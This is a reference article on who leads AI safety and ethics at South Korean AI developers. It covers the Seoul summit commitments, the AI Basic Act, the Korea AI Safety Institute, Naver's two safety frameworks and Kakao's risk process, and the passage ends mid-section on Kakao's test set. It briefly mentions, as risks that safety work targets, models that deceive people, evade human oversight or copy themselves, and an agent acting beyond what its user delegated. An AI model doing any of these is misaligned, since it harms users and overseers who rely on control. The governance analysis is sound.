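# AI safety and ethics leads at South Korean AI developers

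## What did the six companies promise at the 2024 Seoul summit, and what binds them now?

South Korea is one of the few countries outside the United States and China whose companies train their own large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. Established internet, telecommunications and electronics groups do most of this work. Six of the largest developers are Naver, Kakao, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Samsung Electronics. All six made voluntary public promises about AI at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Since 22 January 2026, they have also been subject to a national law, the AI Basic Act.

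Naver runs South Korea's main search engine and develops the HyperCLOVA X models for its own services and its cloud customers. Kakao operates the messaging app KakaoTalk and builds its Kanana models largely for the app's users. LG AI Research, the LG group's central AI lab, develops the EXAONE models for LG's industrial affiliates and for outside firms and researchers. SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, makes the A.X models and an assistant for its subscribers. KT, the former state telephone company, develops the Mi:dm models and sells AI services to businesses and public bodies. Samsung Electronics uses its Gauss models inside the company and puts AI features into its phones and appliances.

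Three of the six companies entered a state competition to build a national foundation model. LG AI Research and SK Telecom advanced to the second round in January 2026 and Naver's cloud unit was eliminated, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Naver had passed on benchmark scores but failed the independence criteria, Digital Today reported, while LG AI Research came first on all three benchmark evaluations.

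### Safety, ethics and risk posts

An AI safety lead tests what a model can do, looks for ways to make it cause harm and decides which safeguards it needs before release. An AI ethics lead starts from principles such as fairness, privacy and human dignity, and typically writes a code of conduct, reviews planned products against it and trains staff. A policy or risk officer handles legal duties, government relations and the company's exposure if something goes wrong.

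One Korean company may set up a dedicated centre for AI safety and ethics work, while another leaves it to a strategy, public policy or compliance division. During the Seoul summit, LG AI Research signed an agreement with UNESCO on an online AI ethics course, with its director and the head of its strategy division attending (LG, 2024). A job title alone doesn't show whether its holder has the power to hold back a release.

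### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered points under three outcomes.

Outcome 1 concerns the management of risk. Signatories promise to:

- I. assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life of the model, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training
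- II. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, monitor how close a model comes to them, and explain how they chose them
- III. explain how they will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- IV. lay down what they will do when a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, neither develop nor deploy it if no safeguard can keep the risk below that level
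- V. keep investing in their ability to do all this.

Outcome 2 concerns accountability:

- VI. keep to points I–V, with internal governance, assigned roles and responsibilities, and enough resources.

Outcome 3 concerns openness towards outsiders:

- VII. publish how they carry out points I–VI, except where publication would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and share the withheld detail with trusted bodies such as the home government
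- VIII. explain how, if at all, governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its framework.

Points II and IV matter most. A company might, for example, set its threshold at a model being able to give a layperson real help in making a biological weapon. It would then test each new model for that ability. If a model had it, the company would add filters and access controls, test those too, and withhold the model if they failed. Setting the threshold beforehand matters because a company with a finished product and a launch date has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable.

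The signatories had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. The Midas Project (2025), a US watchdog group, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025.

No one can enforce these promises in court, and they apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Either Korean signatory could argue that the commitments cover none of its models because even its best one trails the leaders.

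Naver and Samsung Electronics are the only Korean companies among the 16 that the UK government's press release lists as signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the total at twenty. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a page kept by METR, a US organisation that evaluates AI models, also lists twenty. The four that were not among the original 16 are 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia. Kakao, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and KT are on neither METR's list nor the original one.

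### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

All six Korean companies joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge of 22 May 2024. The Korea Times (2024) named them among 14 founding companies and described the pledge as a voluntary commitment. The annex to the full text also lists all six ("The World and Japan" Database, *Seoul AI Business Pledge*, 2024).

| Subject | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul AI Business Pledge |
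|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Across the model's life, including before deployment | Research to "enable robust evaluations", "where appropriate" |
| Risk thresholds | Set in advance, with reasons and examples | None |
| Promise to stop | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | None |
| Internal governance | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources | "Robust internal governance and risk management policies" |
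| Publication | Safety framework by the summit in France | None |
| Outside involvement | Explanation of how, if at all, outsiders take part | External evaluation results considered "where appropriate" |
| Korean signatories | Naver, Samsung Electronics | All six |

The pledge's governance commitments come closest to a real obligation. Signatories commit to policies for identifying and evaluating risks, using the results of internal evaluations in model development, and responding to safety incidents. But they don't have to publish those policies, so outsiders have no published policy to hold them to. Much of the rest concerns investment, help for small firms, training and equal access to technology.

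The pledge's signatories also "recognize" the stricter Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among other international documents, and say they will work towards responsible development in line with them. Kakao, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and KT have therefore expressed support for the Commitments, but they have not taken on the thresholds or the deadline, and it would be a stretch to read "recognize" as a promise to stop development.

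### How outside assessors rate Naver and Samsung

Naver published its AI Safety Framework in June 2024, well before the deadline. The first version covered loss of control and misuse, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI*. METR lists it among twelve published company policies.

Samsung's position is less clear. As of December 2025, METR listed the company under a separate heading and noted that it had published an "on-device AI Safety Framework", which covers AI that runs on the phone or appliance itself. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight of the twenty signatories as having broken the promise to publish a framework. METR names six companies without one, so the count reaches eight only if it includes Samsung and IBM. Whether Samsung's on-device framework meets the commitment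 depends on whether it addresses severe risks, and neither source reports that it does.

The Midas Project issued grades on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. It checked whether each of the original 16 signatories had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise, and ten had not. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The announcement gives no grade for either Korean company.

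In December 2025, the French nonprofit SaferAI published a far more detailed assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored twelve frameworks, including Naver's, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and firm commitments earn more than phrases such as "may consider". Naver scored 10% overall, eleventh of the twelve, ahead of Cohere. The median was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest score, 34%.

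Naver scored 7% for risk identification, 7% for risk analysis and evaluation, 8% for risk treatment and 18% for governance. Only its governance score came near the median of 20%. On governance, the assessors looked for a dedicated executive risk officer. Only Anthropic described one in detail, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role, but Naver's document did neither.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark for these percentages. Even a company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would score only 54%. They graded documents, so a firm with careful internal testing but a short public text would do badly. They also checked whether a process was described, not whether it was any good. Samsung was not among the twelve companies they graded. Naver's score is for its first framework, and the company published a new version on 7 July 2026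 (NAVER, *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, 2026).

### What the AI Basic Act requires

The AI Basic Act is the first set of binding rules. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, divides the Act's duties into three tracks: transparency, safety for frontier models, and governance of high-impact AI. These correspond to Article 31, Article 32 and Articles 33 to 35 in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English edition (KLRI, 2026).

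The transparency rules have the widest practical reach. Providers must clearly disclose the AI origin of images, video or audio that people could mistake for real, but an invisible label in the metadata is enough for other AI-generated content (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). A deepfake video must show a logo throughout, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, though the guidelines allow less intrusive notices in artistic works.

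The Act classes AI systems as high-impact when they are used where they can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. Their operators must have a plan for protecting users, a way for people to supervise the system and intervene, and documents showing what they did to secure safety. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that operators have a softer duty to "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they build the system into a product.

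Article 32 is the part closest to the Seoul commitments. It applies only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters would need roughly 170 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. A model must also meet two other criteria, which the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists as state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

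A developer above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and manage safety incidents. The draft notice described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* also requires it to submit the results to the authorities. None of these sources mentions a duty like the one in point IV to stop development.

Jie reported that in January 2026 the government believed no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the criteria of Article 32, which would exclude every model from the six companies. Officials also said that no domestic service then counted as high-impact, although fully self-driving cars might later. On that reading, only the transparency requirements had an immediate effect on the six companies. Korean models have advanced since then. In August 2026 the science ministry announced that Epoch AI, a US research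 institute, had listed models from all four teams in the national project as "notable", according to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026). That label does not mean that a model has passed 10²⁶ operations.

Penalties are light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,300), or 0.003% of one trillion won in annual revenue. The authorities may impose a fine only if a company ignores an order to correct a breach. The government has also promised not to investigate or sanction companies during a grace period of at least one year, so no company faces a fine before late January 2027. Officials have said they may extend the period.

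Companies still do not know exactly who carries which duty under the AI Basic Act. The lawyer Kang Ji-won and others discussed the gaps at an event in Seoul on 16 November 2026. Critics said the division of duties was unclear and there were too few procedures for assigning blame when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident (김, ZDNet Korea, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 2026). Amendments in force since 21 July 2026 mostly promote the industry, for instance by having public bodies consider AI products first (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026).

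Stricter rules are under discussion. Members of parliament introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another would make companies set in advance what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) may do. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that the government should amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, and that defence and security should have a separate law (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

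### The Korea AI Safety Institute

The Korea AI Safety Institute is the state body with the technical knowledge to check company claims. It opened on 27 November 2024 and has a legal basis in Article 12 of the Act. The institute's *AI Safety Assessment* lists its tasks as classifying risks that need national attention, developing evaluation methods with industry and universities, and building test data and tools. Its examples of such risks include models that could help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, and models that could deceive people, get round human oversight or copy themselves without consent.

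Kim Myung-joo, the director, has presented the institute as a helper to companies from the start. In January 2025 he told Asia Economy (*AI Safety Research Director*) that it would build a risk management system with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao, and that he would act as a "Sherpa" for firms entering foreign markets. He said the institute would keep its evaluation results confidential. That may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it means the public cannot compare a company's promises with the institute's findings.

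His most recent account is a 19 November 2026 interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. By then the institute had done safety evaluations for the national foundation model project and taken part in a pre-release evaluation with Kakao. Kim stressed that the institute supplies evidence and does not license or stop releases. Companies and the government decide whether to launch a system or restrict its functions.

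The main obstacle Kim named was getting access to models before release. He said companies do not grant access just because the institute wants to run a test, and Korea would have to secure it through diplomacy and regulation. So far, access depends on agreements such as the one Anthropic signed with the science ministry, which provides for joint evaluation of model safety in Korean. Testing in Korean matters because, as Kim pointed out, the same model can give different safety results in Korean and in English.

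Kim now worries most about AI agents, whose mistakes can harm people who never used them. He wants a person to approve any step that is hard to undo, such as deleting important files or spending money. He also wants companies to keep logs so that investigators can trace the cause of an accident. The institute has asked the government for a test facility that Korean companies would share and that would be cut off from outside networks. It also plans to open a portal for public reports of AI harm as early as the beginning of 2027.

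## Who leads AI safety at Naver, and what does its framework require?

Naver's senior executive for AI safety is Yoo Bong-seok, chief responsibility officer since 1 February 2026. An AI Safety Center has operated within Yoo's office since March 2026, but no public source names its head. Song Dae-seop, Naver's AI safety policy leader, presented the company's current framework in July 2026.

Naver has published two frameworks, which cover largely different risks. ASF Beta (June 2024) covers loss of control and misuse. ASF 2.0 (July 2026) omits loss of control and covers harm to people through Naver's own services, such as search and shopping.

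### The people in charge since 2024

Naver initially placed AI safety directly under its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon. It set up the Future AI Center, with about 100 people, on 1 January 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. Ha Jung-woo led the centre while also heading the AI Innovation Center at Naver's cloud unit. The same centre was responsible for advancing Naver's AI technology, assessing its risks and making it safer.

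Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, announced at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024 that safety guidelines would follow in June. Lee's main worry was uniformity, because a search engine lets people choose among results while an AI assistant gives them one answer. Lee therefore wanted many models that respect each region's culture, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*. Choi expressed the same view when the guidelines came out on 17 June, saying that local and cultural contexts "not only influence AI's performance but also its safety".

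Ha represented Naver abroad and to researchers. The company served as a technical expert to the United Nations' advisory body on AI, which Ha discussed in The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Participates in UN AI Advisory Group Report*. In early November 2024, Ha and Lee Hwa-ran, then leader of the Naver AI Safety Lab, met Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now warns about the dangers of AI. Bengio proposed the meeting because he was interested in how a company applies safety rules during development, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Meets 'AI Four Kings' Bengio... Strengthening Cooperation for 'Safe AI'*. They discussed AI agents, openly released models such as Meta's Llama, and the Korea AI Safety Institute, which was about to open.

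Ha's remarks on safety were mostly about practice. In a company release of 6 December 2024, Ha attributed Naver's reputation to "effectively enforcing specific and realistic safety policies", worked out with the teams that build its services (NAVER, 2024).

Ha left Naver in June 2025 to become President Lee Jae-myung's senior secretary for AI policy. That job had ended by 18 August 2026, when Kim (2026) called Ha a former senior secretary in *Kakao's Lightweight Language Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment*.

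Yoo Bong-seok's background is in policy and risk management, not AI research. Yoo headed the division for both before Naver announced the promotion on 20 January 2026, and the new post covers policy and risk systems for the whole company (The Asia Business Daily's *NAVER Appoints Three New C-Level Leaders to "Enhance AI Competitiveness"*). The appointment partly provides the executive risk officer that SaferAI's assessors found lacking in ASF Beta, but AI is only one of Yoo's responsibilities.

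The AI Safety Center followed in March. NAVER (2026) describes it as a dedicated organisation that stays independent while training and supporting the teams that run the services. Moving safety out of a unit that also had to advance the technology is an improvement in principle. It is harder to judge whether the centre has the technical strength to challenge the service teams, since ASF 2.0 gives neither its size nor its budget. Press reports of Song's July talk give a title but don't identify Song as a member of the centre.

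### How ASF Beta handles loss of control

NAVER (2024) defines loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", which it says goes far beyond the effects of today's automation. It defines misuse as using AI systems to develop biochemical weapons, or otherwise using them against their original purpose.

Two months later, NAVER (2024) explained in a blog post that people might lose control of AI by giving too much power to highly intelligent systems or by leaving decisions to them altogether. In this account, people could lose control even if no machine tried to seize it. The post also described a third kind of risk, technical limitations such as false answers, biased data and copyright violations, and called it the most immediate. ASF Beta mentions technical limitations but has no procedure for them.

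For loss of control, Naver uses what it calls a risk assessment scale. The scale has three levels of technology:

- **Hyperscale AI** has no review cycle.
- **Frontier AI**, the most capable systems that exist or will exist within a few years, gets a review every three months, or earlier if performance has risen sixfold.
- **Future AI** will get a review cycle once people know what it can do.

A sixfold rise in performance is hard to measure with test scores. If a model scores 20 out of 100, no successor can score six times as much. Naver accepts the amount of computing used in training as an indicator, because bigger systems usually perform better. If the last model took 10²⁴ operations to train, a successor that took 6 × 10²⁴ would need an early review. The indicator misses gains from better data or training methods, which can make a model more capable without more computing. Those gains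 would not be assessed until the quarterly review.

The larger weakness of ASF Beta is that it specifies when Naver should check a model for loss of control but includes no test for it. It also defines no result that would require the company to change or abandon a model.

### The misuse matrix

To address misuse, Naver asks whether a system serves a general or a special purpose, and whether its need for safety guardrails is low or high. The answers determine which of four rules applies.

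| Purpose | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until the company has taken further safety measures |
| Special | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

Naver would restrict an AI tool that helps chemists develop new biochemical materials to people with the right qualifications, even if the tool had a low need for guardrails, because it has a special purpose. Naver's press release of 17 June 2024 uses almost the same example. If testers found that the tool could also guide a qualified user through making a weapon, Naver would reclassify it and not deploy it.

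A general chatbot that writes emails and helps with homework starts in the top row. Suppose testers get it to explain how to produce a nerve agent. Naver would have to block the dangerous capability and test that the block works before releasing the chatbot to everyone, and would keep monitoring it afterward. The same chemical knowledge can still be acceptable in a restricted tool.

The strictest cell of the matrix, at the bottom right, rules out deployment. But elsewhere in the framework, and in the press release, Naver allows any system with a high need for guardrails to be deployed once the company has sufficiently reduced its risks. On that reading, the cell only delays deployment, much like the one above it.

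Naver also had little published testing to support the matrix in 2024. It tested its HyperCLOVA X models on three Korean datasets, SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ, which cover sensitive questions and social bias. That April it held a public red-teaming challenge in which participants tried to provoke models into harmful answers in seven areas, including disinformation, cyberattacks and discrimination. The company's own red team covered 14 areas, including hate speech and copyright. This work is useful, and much of it deals with Korean social issues that foreign benchmarks could easily miss. But bias tests don't measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the framework's main example of misuse.

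Under ASF Beta, the Future AI Center brings teams together to discuss risks, a risk management working group chooses which issues to raise, and the board or its risk management committee decides.

### How ASF 2.0 classifies a service

Naver's ASF 2.0 starts with who or what an AI service might harm: users, other members of society, and the AI service ecosystem. For each, it aims to protect life and physical safety, protect economic value, and prevent unjust discrimination, which gives nine kinds of risk.

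Naver gives no examples for the nine, but they might apply to a shopping agent, which finds products and helps people buy them. The agent could order the wrong item and cost a user money. It could recommend a faulty heater that burns down a neighbour's flat, harming the physical safety of someone who never used the agent. If the ecosystem includes merchants on Naver's platform, ranking small sellers low for no good reason would be both an economic and a discriminatory harm.

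An impact matrix then determines how much care the service needs.

| Type of service | Rating | What Naver does |
|---|---|---|
| Special domain, high impact | High risk | Impact assessment before launch, continuing safety evaluations after it |
| Special domain, low impact | Notable risk | Safety measures fitted to the service before launch |
| General domain, broad scope | Notable risk | Safety measures fitted to the service before launch |
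| General domain, narrow scope, low impact | Low risk | Basic safety measures, then fixes after launch |

The special domain covers the areas in which the AI Basic Act recognises high-impact AI. Shopping does not obviously qualify, so the agent would fall in the general domain. Its scope is broad and its risk notable because it deals with many kinds of product and a very large public. The matrix would require Naver to design safeguards before launch, such as asking the user to confirm each payment, but not to carry out a formal impact assessment.

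That could change as a service grows. *If You Don't Know, Just Ask* (Lee, 2026) reports that AI Tab, Naver's conversational search service, was due to expand into real estate and health in the second half of 2026. Some health functions might count as high-impact AI and move into the special domain.

A drawback of borrowing the legal category is that, if Naver follows the government's narrow reading, its strictest rating would have applied to no service in January 2026. Naver is free to read the category more broadly, and a public list of the services it places in the special domain would show whether it does.

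### CHEC 2.0 and the three layers of oversight

Naver carries out all this through a consultation process, CHEC 2.0. The first version, from 2022, dealt with ethics. Service teams discussed their plans with policy staff from the earliest stage rather than submitting a finished product for inspection. Park Woo Chul, a Naver attorney, explained the approach at the UN in Geneva on 5 December 2024: "Without understanding the on-site situation, AI ethics principles can become mere platitudes."

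The new version of Naver's AI safety framework adds the safety of models and services, and how to tell users about AI-generated content. It applies from planning to evaluation after launch. Lee (2026) reported in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* that Naver applied it to AI Tab from design to the service's release in June 2026.

Consultation lets safety staff learn of problems while they are still easy to fix, but advisers who have helped shape a product may find it harder to oppose its launch.

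ASF 2.0 divides responsibility among three layers:

1. Service teams put the framework into practice, with guidance from the AI Safety Center.
2. The AI Safety Center and the risk management working group, both under the chief responsibility officer, manage the work across the company.
3. The board of directors, through its risk management committee, makes the final decisions.

ASF 2.0 gives the centre, the middle layer, the tasks of guiding, training and managing, but no stated power to stop a launch. It also doesn't specify which cases must go to the board, so a service team and the centre could agree on a risky product without the board hearing of it.

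### The progress report and the ISO certificate

In September 2026, Naver published an *AI Safety Progress Report* with examples of how it applies ASF 2.0 in its services (정, *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개*, 2026). The company has divided the risks of its AI services into 110 items and run 10,000 checks (Edaily, *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증*, 2026). Naver reasons that the same model poses different risks in search, shopping and a weather service. It uses the list from planning a service until after its launch (Newsway, *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로*, 2026).

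A list of 110 items is far more useful to a product team than nine broad headings. The number of checks is less informative for outsiders, who need to know how many the services failed, how serious the failures were and what Naver changed as a result.

On 3 November 2026 Naver announced that its AI Tab service had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The outside auditor, LRQA, examined Naver as both the producer of the AI models and the provider of the service, according to 박 (2026), in *네이버 'AI탭', 경영시스템 국제표준 ISO·IEC 42001 획득*. LRQA rated CHEC 2.0 as good practice. 박 also names two internal tools, N-ARTI for classifying risks and N-ASET for evaluating safety.

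Yoo said at the time that safety and trust matter as much as convenience once AI searches and acts for the user, and promised to extend the system to Naver's other agents. The certificate is good evidence that the company has documented procedures and that an independent body has checked them. But ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, so a certified company can still release a model with dangerous abilities.

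### Why Naver changed its framework

Naver gives three reasons for ASF 2.0. It is building AI into its existing services, a strategy it calls On-Service AI. Those services now combine several models, some from other companies, whereas in 2024 a single large model usually handled every request. The AI Basic Act has also come into force. On 8 July 2026, Song summed up the task as how to "safely design and operate services used by tens of millions of people". 박 (2026), in *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개*, explained that the old framework used performance as its only criterion, while the new one looks at context, use and impact.

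| | ASF Beta | ASF 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Loss of control; misuse | Harm to life and safety; economic harm; unjust discrimination |
| Main object of review | AI systems, above all frontier models | Services, including combinations of models |
| Timing | Every three months or at a sixfold rise in performance, for loss of control | From planning to after launch, with no fixed interval |
| Strictest rule | Do not deploy | Impact assessment before launch and continuing evaluations |
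| Dedicated unit | Future AI Center | AI Safety Center |
| Final decision | Board or its risk management committee | Board, through its risk management committee |

These are good reasons to review services as well as models. Two models that are safe separately may cause harm together, such as when one passes a user's private data to the other. But the contrast with 2024 is slightly exaggerated, because the Korean text of ASF Beta (NAVER, 2024) already defined an AI system as including both models and services.

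ASF 2.0 expressly builds on ASF Beta's misuse category but omits its loss-of-control category, and none of the three reasons explains why. Yet Naver also writes that AI services are starting to reason and act on their own within limits that users set, and that it will examine risks that need a new definition. Such agents make human control a more practical concern than it was in 2024.

Still, there is a reasonable case for the omission. Lee reported that Naver has chosen to combine AI with its own services instead of competing with the largest foreign companies on general-purpose models. A company whose models trail the most advanced ones is unlikely to be the first to build a system that escapes human control. Naver's users are much more likely to be harmed by bad purchases and false answers than by such a system. But Naver has not made this argument, and the argument would not apply to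 powerful outside models that Naver builds into its own agents.

It is also unclear whether ASF Beta still applies. Naver keeps the document on its website and has not marked it as withdrawn. Its cover now lists the AI Safety Center as the manager, so somebody revised it after the centre opened in March 2026. That suggests the document is still in use, which would leave its quarterly reviews in force for frontier models. But its governance chapter still assigns work to the Future AI Center, and ASF 2.0 refers to the Beta as an earlier stage. The version numbers and the press coverage also suggest that ASF 2.0 replaced it. Naver could resolve the question by stating whether the Beta still applies, or by publishing the result of a recent quarterly review.

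### Does either version set risk thresholds?

ASF Beta partly fulfills Naver's promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to set thresholds. It has a rule for withholding dangerous systems, but the rule depends on whether the need for guardrails is "low" or "high". Naver has published no test or score that separates the two, so two teams could classify the same chatbot differently.

The sixfold rise in performance is the only number in ASF Beta that resembles a threshold, and it just triggers an earlier review. The rule on withholding systems applies only to deployment, while the Commitments also cover stopping development.

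ASF 2.0 is further from meeting the promise. It has no severe-risk threshold and doesn't define "high" or "low" impact, and its highest rating leads to more assessment rather than a ban. Naver writes that it uses safety evaluations to determine whether a service meets its standards, which implies that a service can fail, but it has published neither the standards nor the consequences of failing them.

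Naver would find it hard to argue that the Commitments never applied to its models, because it called HyperCLOVA X a frontier AI model in its August 2024 blog post, three months after signing them.

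## Who leads AI safety and ethics at Kakao and LG AI Research?

Kim Kyung-hoon leads AI safety at Kakao and spoke publicly in that role in October 2026. Kim Se-woong, a vice president, chaired the company's committee on AI and technology ethics that month. No public source appears to name the head of LG AI Research's AI Ethics Office, but Kim Yoo-chul, head of strategy, and Kim Myoung-shin, principal policy officer, spoke for the lab on AI ethics in 2025.

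Neither company has promised to set risk thresholds, but both have published more about their internal procedures than the Seoul AI Business Pledge calls for.

### Kakao's safety team and ethics committee

Kakao's ethics work is older than its safety team. It began with a charter on algorithm ethics in 2018, followed by a technology ethics committee in 2022, according to *카카오 "AI 윤리, 선언만으론 부족"…서비스 전 과정 위험 관리* (박, 2026). In April 2024 Kakao turned the committee, which had inspected how affiliates handled technology ethics, into a Group Technology Ethics Subcommittee, then led by Lee Sang-ho. The subcommittee was meant to find risks early and manage policy for the whole group.

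Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes '2024 Group Technology Ethics Report'... Enhancing Safety and Transparency* describes three policies the subcommittee introduced that year: a new warning in the group's ethics guidelines against excessive reliance on AI, rules for employees' use of generative AI, and a safety checklist. The checklist has the most practical effect because teams must go through it whenever they launch or update an AI service. It divides development into four stages, from planning to monitoring, and covers seven items, including bias and transparency.

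Kim Se-woong's committee now has "AI" in its name and seven outside advisers, who helped write a new set of ethics principles in early October 2026. A photograph in *사람 대신 일하는 AI, 통제는 어떻게…카카오, 윤리 원칙 마련* (최, 2026) shows three Kakao employees with seven outsiders, mostly professors. One of the seven is Kim Myung-joo, director of the Korea AI Safety Institute. The head of the state body that evaluates Kakao's AI therefore seems to advise the company on its rules too. That gives Kakao good advice, but it makes the institute a less independent check.

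### How a service passes through Kakao ASI

Kakao announced the Kakao AI Safety Initiative, or Kakao ASI, on 23 October 2024. It covers an AI system from design to updates and has three parts:

- Ethics principles. There are ten in Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework*, including non-discrimination, privacy and user protection.
- A risk management cycle. Staff identify a risk, assess it and respond to it, then repeat the process as the system changes. Kakao calls a risk technical if the AI causes it and ethical if a person does.
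- Risk governance. Decisions pass through three levels: the AI Safety team, the committee that manages risk across the company, and the highest decision-making body (Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification*).

For example, the developers of Kanana Template, which makes AI videos from photos exchanged on KakaoTalk, would first describe the service to AI Safety, which looks for risks before launch. These might be technical, such as the model producing a sexual image that nobody requested, or ethical, such as a pupil using the model to humiliate a classmate. AI Safety would send back an opinion, and the developers would change the service, perhaps by blocking certain prompts.

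Once AI Safety finds the remaining risk acceptable, it reports to the company-wide risk body. The service launches after that body approves it. Kim Kyung-hoon described this process at Kakao's developer conference on 13 October 2026, according to 박 (2026), *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다…카카오, 세이프티 장치 마련 속도*.

This is a clearer approval step than any in Naver's ASF 2.0, and it puts the final decision outside the team that wants to launch. But Kakao has not published what it counts as an acceptable risk, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have to reject a particular service or could accept more risk.

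Kim Kyung-hoon also acknowledged that it is hard to put every service through the full process. For services that don't go through it, Kakao relies on guidance that AI Safety distributes in advance: the checklist, the policy on generative AI, and guidelines on developing AI services, transparency and using AI safely in development. This is a sensible way to spread a small team's knowledge, but it means developers judge some services themselves. Kakao has not explained how it selects the services that get a full review.

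### What ASI 2.0 adds for AI agents

Kim Kyung-hoon presented ASI 2.0 at the same conference. It keeps the ethics principles and the risk cycle but adds a risk classification for AI agents, with three types, five risks and twelve detailed risks. Each risk has its own test scenarios, which Kakao uses to write guidelines on technical safeguards.

The press coverage doesn't list the three types or the twelve detailed risks. In another talk that day, Ha Jin-hwa, a senior manager in AI Safety, named five areas of agent risk: who holds control, the agent's goals, its authority, the resources it consults, and its interactions. These may be the five risks of ASI 2.0, although the coverage doesn't report either speaker saying so.

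Kakao can check each answer a chatbot gives. An agent takes several steps, and Ha warned that its connected actions can be a problem even when every answer looks normal. For example, an agent asked to find a restaurant for Friday might also read the user's messages to see who is coming, book a table and pay a deposit. None of those steps is harmful in itself, but the user only asked for a search.

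Kim Kyung-hoon therefore wants a device that detects, at each step, whether an agent has gone beyond what the user delegated to it. Kakao has not yet built this into its services. Kim promised to do so as soon as possible but gave no date.

| In use by October 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|
| Review by AI Safety and approval by the company-wide risk body, for some services | Detection of agents that exceed their delegated authority |
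| Checklist for AI launches and updates | New ethics checklist, due by the end of 2026 |
| Kakao's own evaluation platform and test sets | Routine safety tests before release for every in-house model that Kakao makes public |
| Invisible watermarks in Kanana Template, since September 2026 | Wider testing of multimodal models and agents |

Under the new checklist, a team describes the features of its service, screens it for risks, and then checks whether the right controls are in place. Kakao links the five areas to controls such as human oversight, an emergency stop and limits on access to data. It also plans to add risks to children, using a classification from the OECD and UNICEF. On 13 October Ha said that the checklist and the new principles were in the last stage of review, so it is too early to judge how well they work.

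### AssurAI and the Kanana-2 results

Kakao staff used to test models by hand, sending each one a set of prompts, then reading and scoring the answers. As the number of models grew, Kakao built an evaluation platform to automate the work.

One of its test sets is AssurAI, which Kakao developed with the Telecommunications Technology Association and the university KAIST in a science ministry project. It has 9,560 items in 35 risk categories and reflects Korean society and culture. It covers text, images and audio, as well as prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

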